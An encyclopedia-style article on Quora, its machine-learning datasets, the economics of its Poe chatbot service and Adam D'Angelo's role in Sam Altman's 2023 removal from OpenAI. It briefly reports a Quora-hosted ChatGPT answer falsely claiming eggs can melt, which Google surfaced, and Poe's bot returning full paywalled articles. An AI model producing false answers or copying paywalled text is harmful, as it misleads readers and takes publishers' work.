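# Quora, Poe and Adam D'Angelo's seat on the OpenAI board

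## Quora, its founder and the question data it gave to AI research

Quora is an American website where users ask and answer questions. Adam D'Angelo and Charlie Cheever, both formerly of Facebook, founded the company in June 2009. D'Angelo ran it until November 2026, when John Peacock succeeded him as chief executive and he became executive chair. He has also sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2018. In December 2022 Quora announced Poe, a service that gives users access to AI models from many companies, including OpenAI. In November 2023 D'Angelo and three other OpenAI directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Critics have argued that Poe gave him a conflict of interest that affected his vote. Both Quora's dealings with AI and D'Angelo's board seat predate Poe.

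D'Angelo, born in 1984, went to school with Mark Zuckerberg at Phillips Exeter Academy, where they worked on a program that suggested music. He won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2002 and earned a computer science degree from the California Institute of Technology. According to Asana's *Adam D’Angelo*, a biography from the work-management software company whose board he joined in 2008, he held senior posts at Facebook from June 2005 to June 2008. He became its first chief technology officer in November 2006. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Adam D’Angelo*, he built the initial infrastructure for Facebook's news feed and ad targeting, and led the team behind its platform for outside developers.

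OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory when D'Angelo joined its board. He said he joined because he thought work toward general AI, done with safety in mind, was important and underappreciated. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive, and had to put OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' interests. The board then had three members who worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five who did not (D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis). Helen Toner and the former congressman Will Hurd joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. OpenAI (2021) said it appointed Hurd because it needed expertise in public policy. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial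 stake in the new company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These rules did not cover a director whose own company bought from OpenAI or competed with it, which in 2019 would have seemed an unlikely problem for the head of a question-and-answer site.

### The question site

Quora opened to friends and former colleagues of its founders in December 2009 and to the public in June 2010, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. Well-known people in the technology industry answered questions on it directly, which drew the first users. In May 2012 the company raised $50 million at a valuation of $400 million. TechCrunch reported at the time that D'Angelo put in $20 million of that himself, though Contrary Research credits the money to Cheever. Cheever stepped back to an advisory role that September, and D'Angelo kept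 a high degree of control. D'Angelo has therefore been an owner of Quora as well as its manager.

Quora's audience grew from 100 million monthly visitors in 2016 to 190 million in April 2017 and 300 million in September 2018. The Hertz Foundation's undated biography, *Adam D’Angelo*, gives a later figure of over 400 million. Quora carried no advertising until April 2016, when Uber became its first advertiser, and it took in only $20 million in 2018. In May 2019, investors valued it at $2 billion, a hundred times that revenue, in a $60 million round led by Valor Equity Partners. Several other investors declined to take part, citing the company's poor record of making money. Quora laid off staff in January 2020.

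Quora then tried to earn money from its contributors' work. It had already been paying some users to post through a partner program. In August 2021 it let writers put answers behind a paywall and launched Quora+, a subscription that gave access to those answers for $5 a month or $50 a year. A few months earlier it had dropped its real-name rule, which was meant to make answers more credible.

D'Angelo, meanwhile, had begun to present Quora as part of the history of AI. *Knowledge Sharing and AI* (D'Angelo, 2019), a slide presentation, runs from spoken language through the printing press and the internet to "Today: AI", the stage to which he assigned Quora. Another slide shows a loop in which better knowledge sharing improves AI, better AI improves knowledge sharing, and so on up to a "Singularity". Quora had by then already contributed two public datasets to AI research, both of which came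 out of problems in running the site.

### Question Pairs

The first problem was that users kept posting the same question in different words. Quora wanted a single page for each distinct question, as it explained in a 2017 announcement reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and another question about choosing between Java and Python. The same answer serves both, although the second question has a different structure and is more than twice as long.

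Quora Question Pairs contains 404,290 pairs of questions, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quora"*. Each pair has a human label, duplicate or not duplicate. Quora also ran a contest on the data at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and scored it by log loss. For each pair, a model gave a probability *p* that the two questions were duplicates. The penalty was −ln *p* if the label was "duplicate" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was not, and the score was the average penalty over all pairs. A model that always gave 0.5 would score 0.693, and a perfect one would score zero. An entry by YuriyGuts that finished in the top 2 percent scored 0.135, equivalent to giving the correct labels a geometric mean probability of about 87 percent.

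Some of that success had little to do with the meaning of the questions. Entrants found that they could predict labels from the structure of the file, for instance from how many times a question appeared in it, and they called these features "magic". InData Labs, a data-science company that took part, notes that it was unclear whether such features would be useful to Quora's business. The counts reflected how Quora had assembled its data, and a newly posted question would not have them, so a model that relied on them would lose that help on the live site.

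In *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) tried a range of models and found, when they examined the errors, that some of the labelling was subjective. Their best performer was one of their simplest, a network that pools the words of a question without regard to their order. It beat more complicated models designed to read words in sequence, which raises doubts about the dataset as a test of language understanding.

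The dataset nevertheless became a standard test for language models. In 2018 it became one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that researchers used for several years to compare these models, with accuracy and F1 (a measure explained below) as the task's scores. In the labelled examples on Hugging Face, two phrasings of a question about why people consider Christopher Columbus a villain count as duplicates. A question about how to know that you are in love and another about how to know that you no longer are do not, though they differ by only a few words. A third pair is labelled "not duplicate", though a reasonable person could disagree: one question asks which question most changed your perception of life, and the other asks for the most important questions you have ever faced and which of them changed your life most.

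Later benchmarks turned the pairs into a search problem for embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the BEIR benchmark of 2021, a model must find the duplicates of one question among roughly half a million others. The larger MTEB collection adopted this task in 2022. OpenAI also tuned and tested its first GPT model on Question Pairs, among other tasks, in a paper published in June 2018, the year D'Angelo joined its board. Anyone could download the data, so OpenAI's use of it is not evidence of a special arrangement between the two organizations.

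### The Insincere Questions contest

Quora's second problem was hostility, and late in 2018 it launched another Kaggle contest, Insincere Questions Classification, with 1.3 million labelled questions and a deadline in February 2019. McLaughlin of the Center for Data Innovation reported that the contest offered $25,000 for the top three entrants. Quora considers a question insincere if its author wants to make a statement rather than get an answer. According to Wang and Ranganathan's *Is this question sincere?*, the company's criteria cover questions that have a non-neutral tone, such as exaggeration about a group of people, are disparaging or inflammatory, rest on false information or absurd assumptions, or use sexual content for shock.

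Insincere questions are rare, so accuracy alone is a poor way to score the contest. According to *QUORA INSINCERE QUESTION CLASSIFICATION*, an entrant's write-up on GitHub, the training file holds 1,306,122 questions, of which 1,225,312 are sincere and 80,810 insincere. A classifier that called every question sincere would be 93.8 percent accurate but would not catch any of the insincere ones.

The contest used the F1 score, which exposes this. Let TP be the number of insincere questions that a classifier flags, FP the number of sincere questions it flags by mistake, and FN the number of insincere questions it misses. Precision is the share of flagged questions that deserved it, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of insincere questions that the classifier caught, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

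F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The classifier that flags nothing has 0 true positives, 0 false positives and 80,810 false negatives, so its F1 is 0. Flagging everything gives perfect recall but only 6.2 percent precision, for an F1 of about 0.12.

Real models show the same gap between the two measures. Wang and Ranganathan trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and compared it with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. Rachha and Vanmane later tuned BERT and three of its relatives, including the slimmed-down ALBERT, in *Detecting Insincere Questions from Text* (2020). The two teams tested their models on different held-out questions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

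| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every question sincere | 93.8% | 0 |
| ALBERT (Rachha and Vanmane) | 95.0% | 0.484 |
| Recurrent network (Wang and Ranganathan) | 95.6% | 0.670 |
| BERT (Wang and Ranganathan) | 95.9% | 0.700 |
| BERT (Rachha and Vanmane) | 96.9% | 0.745 |

Accuracy varies by three points, while F1 ranges from 0 to 0.745. Even an F1 of 0.700 would be too low for a website to act on comfortably. Wang and Ranganathan's BERT reached that score with a precision of 0.645 and a recall of 0.765. At those rates, it would catch about 62,000 insincere questions in the whole training file, miss 19,000 and wrongly flag about 34,000 sincere ones.

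The contest drew 4,037 teams, and its rules shaped their methods as much as the task did. Each entry had to train its model and make its predictions inside Kaggle's system in under two hours on a graphics processor, with no internet access and no outside data except a few approved sets of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words). In *Kaggle Competition*, the entrant who finished eleventh describes working through more than 40 versions under these limits. A baseline built on word counts scored an F1 of 0.434. A pretrained language model called ULMFiT kept running out of memory and reached 0.522. A recurrent network with pretrained word vectors scored 0.691, and later versions improved on it by thousandths at a time, up to 0.707 on the public leaderboard.

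Other high finishers had similar results. The team that came 33rd, with a score of 0.70658 according to *Kaggle Quora Insincere Question Classification Challenge* (2019), took a weighted average of five small recurrent models, as a teammate explains in *Quora Insincere Questions Classification*. A silver medallist's account in Chinese, *Kaggle-Quora Insincere Questions Classification-Solution*, adds that the top solutions blended two sets of word vectors with unequal weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The best score during the contest was about 0.711, and seventh place finished on 0.71 in the rounded figures of CLIST, a site that tracks competition results, so perhaps 0.005 points separated the leaders from 33rd place.

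Such closely bunched scores suggest a ceiling, which the eleventh-placed entrant blamed on the labels. Many looked wrong to this entrant, who concluded that Quora would have gained more from better labels than from better models. Wang and Ranganathan's error analysis supports this. They found that BERT's ten largest errors were all innocent questions labelled insincere, including one on how daughter cells split after mitosis and one on the requirements for foreign students in Canada. BERT had classified them correctly, but these counted as errors. It also had real weaknesses, since it relied heavily on swear words and insults and missed trolling in polite language, such as a question on how many days there are in a week.

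### Quora's text as training material

The two datasets contain only questions, and only a small share of those on the site. Quora's larger asset is its answers, but there is little public record of their use in AI training. The biggest model providers (the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Poe pays to use) do not publish lists of the web pages they train on, so nobody outside them can say how much Quora text went into GPT or Claude. Chatbot developers have an obvious reason to want plentiful, public explanations in question-and-answer form, so they likely used Quora's answers, but this is not documented.

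Quora has made clear that it wants to be paid for its content. It was among the first supporters of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), along with Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, as the RSL Collective announced on 10 September 2025 in *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing*. The standard builds on robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to the programs that crawl a website. Search Engine Land's *New Really Simple Licensing standard could make AI pay* explains that publishers could previously only allow or block a crawler. RSL lets them set a price in machine-readable form, as a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time an AI system uses the content in a response. Crawlers that index pages for search can continue as before.

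Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* called enforcement of RSL an open question on the day of the launch. The finished version, RSL 1.0, came out on 10 December 2025, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025), and still depends on crawler operators choosing to respect its terms. Quora's support for the standard puts the company in an unusual position, because it is asking AI developers to become its customers while it is itself a customer of the model providers through Poe.

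### Junk questions and machine-written answers

The content those customers would be buying has declined in quality. Jacob Stern, writing in The Atlantic in 2024, found that a large number of Quora's questions were junk and many were provocations posing as questions. He blamed the pursuit of profit, writing that the company had loaded the site with advertising and encouraged clickbait, which raised engagement but drove off the people who wrote good answers. He called the result a "state of thriving failure". Nitish Pahwa, in Slate the same year, wrote that cuts in moderation and the end of the real-name rule had let in trolls and spam. Pahwa also blamed the partner program, which paid people to post and so rewarded those who produced poor questions and answers in bulk, often by automated means.

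These are the judgments of two critics, neither of whom measured anything. But the incentives they describe are real and match the history of a company that had a huge audience, a $2 billion valuation and very little revenue. The Insincere Questions data also shows that Quora knew about the provocations by 2018.

Then Quora began to show machine-written answers beside those of its users. In September 2023, Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that people who asked Google whether an egg can melt were told that it can, with advice to use a stove or a microwave. The answer was wrong, since heat sets an egg. Google's software had taken the text from Quora, which had generated it with an OpenAI model and displayed it as an answer from ChatGPT. The mistake was harmless, but the way it reached Google is more worrying, because the featured answer came from a site known for human expertise and readers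 could not easily tell that a machine had written it.

Users also post AI-written answers. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of machine-written text and ran it on posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. The share of Quora posts it attributed to AI rose from 2.06 percent in January 2022 to 38.95 percent in October 2024. Medium's share rose almost as much, while Reddit's rose only from 1.31 to 2.45 percent. Such detectors make mistakes, and the later Quora figure could be off by a good deal. But hardly anyone was posting chatbot answers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, so the 2 percent for that month is roughly the detector's false positive rate at the start. That rate alone can't explain a rise to nearly 39 percent. If the estimate is even roughly right, many of the recent answers a developer bought from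 Quora would have been written by language models.

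## Poe: how Quora resells AI models, 2022 to 2026

Poe grew out of Quora's attempt in 2022 to improve its question site by using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write answers. D'Angelo told Semafor in a 2023 interview that the results were perhaps as good as an average person's, whereas Quora could often find the best expert in the world. The model's advantage was that it could immediately answer a question nobody had asked before, and the user could then ask for clarification. D'Angelo decided that this suited a private chat better than a public page of answers, and in August 2022 Quora started building a separate app.

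He moved ten engineers over from the question site to do it. In *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D’Angelo* (2024), an interview with the venture capital firm Lightspeed, he guessed that a new company would have needed a year or two to recruit an equally good team. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while they were still working. Quora announced Poe three weeks later, on 21 December, and opened it to the public in February 2023. Many similar products appeared at the time, and D'Angelo credits Poe's lead over them partly to Quora's audience, which supplied a significant percentage of Poe's users.

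### A web browser for AI

A Poe user picks a bot and types a message. Poe sends the message, usually with some of the earlier conversation, to the API of the company whose model the bot uses. That company runs the model and returns a reply, which Poe displays. "Customers pay us and then we pay the AI labs," D'Angelo told Semafor. Users pay Poe a subscription, and the model providers charge Poe for the use of their models.

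D'Angelo compared Poe to a web browser or a game console. AI companies were good at research, he argued, but often had no experience building consumer products. Poe would supply the apps, payments and social features, and a company with a good model would want it on Poe just as a game studio wants its game on every console. He expected the number of good models to keep growing because chips were improving, investors were paying for more training, and developers were releasing open-source models. If so, people would need somewhere to find and compare them.

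The comparison is imperfect because a browser company pays nothing when someone opens a web page, while Poe pays a provider for almost every message. Poe's costs therefore rise with its popularity. Most of its main suppliers also sell or give away their own chatbots. D'Angelo conceded in the same interview that OpenAI would learn to build consumer products, though he doubted that every AI company could. Anthropic, which had at first offered its Claude models mainly through partners such as Quora, opened its own chat website to the public in July 2023, and Google and Meta also have chatbots.

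Poe depends on companies that compete with it for the same subscribers. A provider could raise its API prices, keep its newest model for its own app, or sell a subscription on terms that Poe can't match. Having several suppliers gives Poe some protection, since its users can switch to another model without leaving. Poe depends less on Meta for the Llama models, because Meta lets others download them and Poe can use a copy that another company runs. Poe also benefits providers by bringing them paid usage that they did not have to find themselves, and *Quora* (2026), a customer story from the French developer Mistral AI, promotes Poe as a place to use its Mistral Large model. OpenAI was in a more awkward position than the other providers, because one of its directors ran a company that both bought its models and competed with ChatGPT.

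### User-built bots and creator pay

In April 2023 Poe began to let outsiders build bots on the models it carried. The simplest kind, a prompt bot, combines an existing model with standing instructions, such as to act as a Spanish tutor, and requires no programming. A server bot runs on its creator's own computer and can do whatever the creator programs it to do, such as look things up in a database or use a model that Poe doesn't otherwise offer.

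Answering each message costs money, which is a problem for creators of popular bots. Poe addresses this in two ways, according to its *How we cover your costs*. A server bot can call a model already on Poe through Poe itself, which the company recommends. If the bot needs a model from elsewhere, its creator can set a payout high enough to cover the cost of running it.

Quora also announced a programme to pay bot creators in autumn 2023, shortly before OpenAI announced its GPT Store. Parisi (2023), in *Quora Plans to Foster Chatbot Creator Economy with Poe AI*, reported that the programme would cover both kinds of bot, and that D'Angelo expected a market in everything from tutoring and therapy to storytelling. At first Quora paid creators up to $20 for each person their bot led to subscribe.

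Referral pay rewards bots that attract newcomers but does little for those that existing subscribers use every day, so on 8 April 2024 D'Angelo announced that creators could charge per message. Tech.co reported that the creator sets the price, the user pays it in compute points (the units in which Poe meters use), and the creator receives dollars. At one cent a message, a creator would need 2,000 messages to earn the full $20 available for one referral. Poe also gave creators a dashboard, updated daily, that separates their earnings by source.

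A flat price works badly when some replies cost far more than others, so Poe's *Bot Monetization API* describes a variable charge with two steps. Before replying, the bot requests a hold on enough of the user's balance to cover the likely cost. Afterwards, it charges for the work it did. Prices are in thousandths of a US cent, so a creator can bill for very small amounts of computing.

Quora has published little about how much creators earn. *Quora* (Balasinorwala and Schultz, 2025), a profile for Contrary Research, puts payouts in the "tens of millions annually" but gives no source. That is hard to reconcile with the profile's figure of $20 million for the whole company's 2023 revenue, though the revenue figure is itself doubtful because it is identical to the one for 2018. Even if the payout estimate is right, creators' profits would be lower, because some payouts reimburse them for the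 cost of running models. It is also unknown how the money is divided between a few successful developers and many hobbyists.

### The Andreessen Horowitz round

In January 2024 Quora raised $75 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Best of AI's *Quora raised 75m from a16z to grow Poe its AI chat bot*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, gives a valuation of $500 million. Investors had valued Quora at $2 billion in 2019, so its valuation had fallen by three-quarters in under five years, despite the excitement about AI. The new investors would have received roughly 13 to 15 percent of the company, depending on whether the $500 million included their money.

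D'Angelo said that Quora, excluding Poe, was generating more cash than it spent, and that "all of these new funds will be spent on Poe", according to a version of the TechCrunch report on TRPlane. Most of the money was to go to bot creators, in the hope of a network effect in which good bots attract users, who attract more creators. David George, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who led the investment and joined Quora's board, made the case for Poe in *Investing in Quora and Poe* (2024). He compared it to Roblox, a games company that gives its users the tools to make games and a share of the proceeds. He also asked why anyone would pay for a single model when Poe offered all of them for $20 a month.

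Poe's $20 price matched that of OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus. Someone who mostly wanted OpenAI's models could get more use of them by paying OpenAI directly, so Poe was better value only for people who wanted a variety of models.

George wrote that creators had made more than a million bots and that Poe was among the five largest generative AI properties. The number of bots is a poor measure of use, since anyone could make one in a few minutes and many may never have had a second user. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, estimated that Poe's mobile app had 18.4 million installs by October 2023 and 1.22 million monthly active users, or about one for every 15 installs. That is a respectable audience for a product in its first year, but a tiny fraction of the 400 million monthly visitors Quora reported for its question site.

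### Previews, Apps and the developer API

Poe started with text and expanded into other media as providers released new models. By January 2024, it had the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. By March 2025, users could also make video with Google's Veo 2 and speech with a model from ElevenLabs. Neowin's *Quora Poe's cheapest AI subscription plan now starts at $5/mo* (2025) counted around 100 popular models on Poe that month.

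Quora also added ways to create interactive programs on Poe. In July 2024 it released Previews, which let a user ask a bot for a small program, such as a game or a chart, and run it inside the conversation. Poe Apps followed in February 2025. A user describes an app in ordinary language, and a tool built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the code, which the user can then edit. The finished app can call other models on Poe. Poe charges the person using the app for those calls, and in some cases asks for permission first. A hobbyist can therefore publish an app that uses expensive models without paying for other people's use of it.

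In 2025 Quora began letting developers use the models on Poe in software outside Poe. Developers pay with the same points as ordinary subscribers, and Poe's Usage API lets them check their balance and see how many points each query used. Here Poe acts as a wholesaler, buying from model providers and selling to other software makers. A developer gets one account and one bill for many providers, but those providers all sell API access directly too.

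### Compute points and the economics of resale

Poe's early subscriptions limited the number of messages a user could send to each expensive model. That became unwieldy as Poe added models, and it replaced the separate limits with a single balance of compute points. Each bot draws on the balance at its own rate. A long reply from a large model, or a video, uses many more points than a short reply from a small model.

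The length of the conversation matters too. A language model keeps no memory of a chat between messages, so Poe has to send the earlier messages again each time, and providers charge by the amount of text. Suppose each exchange adds 500 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). The twentieth message then carries 10,000 tokens, and the total over all twenty is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens.

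If Poe sent only the newest exchange each time, the total would be 10,000. Some providers discount repeated text, but long chats still cost more. This explains why Poe added a setting in November 2024 to limit how much history a bot uses and so save points (Fla, 2024, *Poe expands subscription options*).

The range of subscription prices has widened at both ends. In November 2024 the cheapest plan cost $9.99 a month for 10,000 points a day, and by March 2025 Quora had halved the price. CostBench's *All Poe Plans & Pricing* listed plans from $4.99 to $249.99 a month in mid-2026. Extra points cost $30 per million and last a year, according to Metronome's *Poe* (2026). The table converts these prices to a common unit, assuming a 30-day month. For the two current plans, it uses the allowances that Balasinorwala and Schultz reported for May 2025.

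| Purchase | Price | Points | Price per million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan, November 2024 | $9.99 a month | 300,000 | $33.30 |
| Cheapest plan, 2026 | $4.99 a month | 300,000 | $16.63 |
| Largest plan, November 2024 | $99.99 a month | 5 million | $20.00 |
| Largest plan, 2026 | $249.99 a month | 12.5 million | $20.00 |
| Extra points, 2026 | $30 | 1 million | $30.00 |

The $4.99 plan seems to be the best value only for someone who uses all 10,000 points every day, because unused points don't carry over to the next day.

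This example uses the real price and points allowance of a Poe subscription, but the points charged per message are assumed. If a cheap model takes 100 points a message, the $4.99 plan covers 100 messages a day, or 3,000 a month, and Poe receives about 0.17 cents for each. If a costly model takes 2,500 points a message, the plan covers four messages a day, or 120 a month, and Poe receives about 4.2 cents for each.

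What Poe keeps depends on how much of the allowance the subscriber uses and how much Poe pays out for it. Let *u* be the share of the allowance used and *c* the amount in dollars that goes to providers and creators for every million points. Then Poe keeps

4.99 − 0.3 × *u* × *c*

dollars a month. Quora doesn't publish *c*, so any value is a guess. At $12 per million points, Poe would keep $1.39 from a subscriber who used everything and $3.19 from one who used half. At $20 it would lose $1.01 on the first and keep $1.99 from the second. The break-even point for a subscriber who uses everything is $16.63. All of this is before staff, servers and app-store fees, and a 30 percent commission to Apple would come to $1.50, enough to wipe out the $1.39.

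Poe therefore relies on subscribers who use less than they pay for, as gyms do. This is risky because its most likely customers are enthusiasts who want to try every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic also have heavy users, but they serve them at the cost of running their own models, whereas Poe pays an API price that normally includes the provider's profit. Quora may have negotiated discounts, but it has not disclosed any.

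### What Poe's usage reports measure

Poe's position between users and providers gives Quora an unusual view of which models people choose. In early 2025, Quora began publishing reports on each model's share of text, image and video use, based on message counts from Poe. In the first report, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 85 percent of text messages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn wide attention that January, rose from almost nothing to a peak of about 7 percent.

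In the next report, from May 2025, DeepSeek R1's share had fallen to about 3 percent by the end of April. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had grown from about 2 percent to about 10 percent of text messages since the start of the year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took around 30 percent of the messages to these models within six weeks of its release. The speed of these changes supports D'Angelo's claim that users would want to move between providers.

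This evidence supports the claim only for Poe's users. People who are happy with ChatGPT have little reason to come to Poe, so its audience leans toward people who like to switch between models. Prices in points also affect the results, because subscribers with a limited balance will save models that use more points for hard questions. A message count treats a one-line query and a long coding task alike, so a model's share of messages can differ a lot from its share of spending. The reports also leave out companies that buy directly from the providers, so they are a poor guide to the market as a whole.

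### Paywalled articles

In June 2024, WIRED found that a user could give Poe's Assistant bot the web address of a paywalled article and receive a file containing the full text. This worked for articles from WIRED, The New York Times and other publications. Quora replied that the user directs the creation of the file, and compared the feature to cloud storage and tools that save web pages for later reading. It said it believed such products were consistent with copyright law.

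The comparison holds for a subscriber who saves an article they have paid to read, but it is weaker for someone without a subscription, because Poe's servers gave them text that the publisher was charging for. Fifteen months later, Quora backed RSL to get AI companies to pay for Quora's own content.

### Layoffs and a new chief executive

In 2023 D'Angelo told Semafor that large language models were very expensive to run, but that "we think we're going to be able to make the economics work". By spring 2026 Poe still could not pay for its own growth. Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams* quotes his Quora Blog post announcing layoffs. He wrote that the question site was profitable and had been supporting Poe, and that it was "time for Poe to stand on its own financially". The cuts fell on Poe's teams and on administrative and sales staff who worked for both products.

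Laffaz writes that D'Angelo announced the cuts on a Friday, but InterviewPal's *Quora Layoffs* (2026) dates them to Monday, 20 April 2026. Quora did not say how many people lost their jobs. InterviewPal estimates 50 to 150.

The announcement makes the 2024 investment look poor. Quora had raised $75 million for Poe, and two years later the product still needed money from Quora's website, which many people expected chatbots to replace. Laffaz points to competition from ChatGPT, the AI search company Perplexity and the providers' own apps. The web-traffic firm Semrush estimates that Poe's website had about 8 million visits in August 2026. That figure excludes the mobile apps, but it is much smaller than the 506 million visits that Balasinorwala and Schultz give for Quora in April 2025.

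John Peacock succeeded D'Angelo as Quora's chief executive in November 2026, according to Quora's blog. D'Angelo still leads Quora's board as executive chair, and he remains a director of OpenAI, one of Poe's main suppliers.

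## The removal and return of Sam Altman, and whether Poe gave D'Angelo a motive

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and by November nobody had replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for OpenAI, and the independent directors D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of the board could remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. That took four votes on a board of six, compared with five on a board of nine. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted no, so all four of the others had to agree. D'Angelo, like each of the other three, could have stopped the removal by withholding his vote.

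Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when Altman was removed, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. He testified that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. When Musk's lawyer asked which of them had made the request, Sutskever answered that it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", who had asked whether Sutskever had screenshots. He then said the request came from either D'Angelo or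 all three directors together, and that he could not remember when.

This is the most specific sworn evidence of what D'Angelo did before the vote, but it is shaky. If Sutskever remembers correctly, D'Angelo wanted proof of accusations that someone else had already made. A careful director would ask for that, but so would one who had already decided to remove Altman and wanted evidence to justify it.

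Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

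Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever believed what she told him. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He suggested people for the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had followed up.

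In the deposition, Sutskever said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". That explanation fits D'Angelo less well than the other board members, since he had run Quora for 14 years and had been on Asana's board for longer.

At least one accusation later received first-hand support. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Murati addressed what appears to be the same episode in video testimony played at the trial in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré,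 2026) reported that Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

### The directors' reasons

The jury also saw video testimony from Toner and McCauley. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the removal and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a fuller version of her answer, in which she added that two of Altman's senior managers had raised concerns with the board. She also testified that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review, according to *Musk v. Altman*, a trial report on the California local news site Piedmont Exedra.

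McCauley gave similar reasons. According to Piedmont Exedra, she spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Altman rejected these descriptions when he took the stand on 12 May, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

D'Angelo does not appear to have explained his vote in public. Before the trial, the court released parts of many depositions. The technology newsletter Sources listed Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the witnesses, but did not list D'Angelo. The closest thing to a statement of his own is the board's joint announcement of the removal, and he may not have written any of it.

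The evidence for D'Angelo's reasons therefore comes from his colleagues. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She would have known what D'Angelo had told her, but she was also defending a decision she had helped make.

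Toner also complained in the same interview that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, saying "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Quora had been developing its own chat app, Poe, since August 2022. If her account is right, D'Angelo's board seat gave him no advance warning of the product that would become Poe's main competitor. OpenAI owed its directors information about a major release, but it had a commercial reason to keep that information from the head of Quora. Nobody is known to have testified that Altman kept quiet for that reason.

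### Five days in November

Sutskever told Altman he was fired on a video call around noon on 17 November 2023, minutes before the public announcement. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that day. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance" as the cause. The board gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, so outsiders came up with their own theories, including that D'Angelo had acted for Quora's benefit.

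Murati became interim chief executive. Altman wanted his job back and insisted that every director who had voted against him resign. The directors agreed in principle on 18 November, but a deadline passed without a deal. The next day Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, mediated. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence for removing Altman, reportedly planned to rehire both men and discussed this with D'Angelo.

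The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as a second interim chief executive. Two other candidates, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had reportedly turned down offers. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. In an open letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever also signed and apologized for his part in the removal. He later testified that he had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way".

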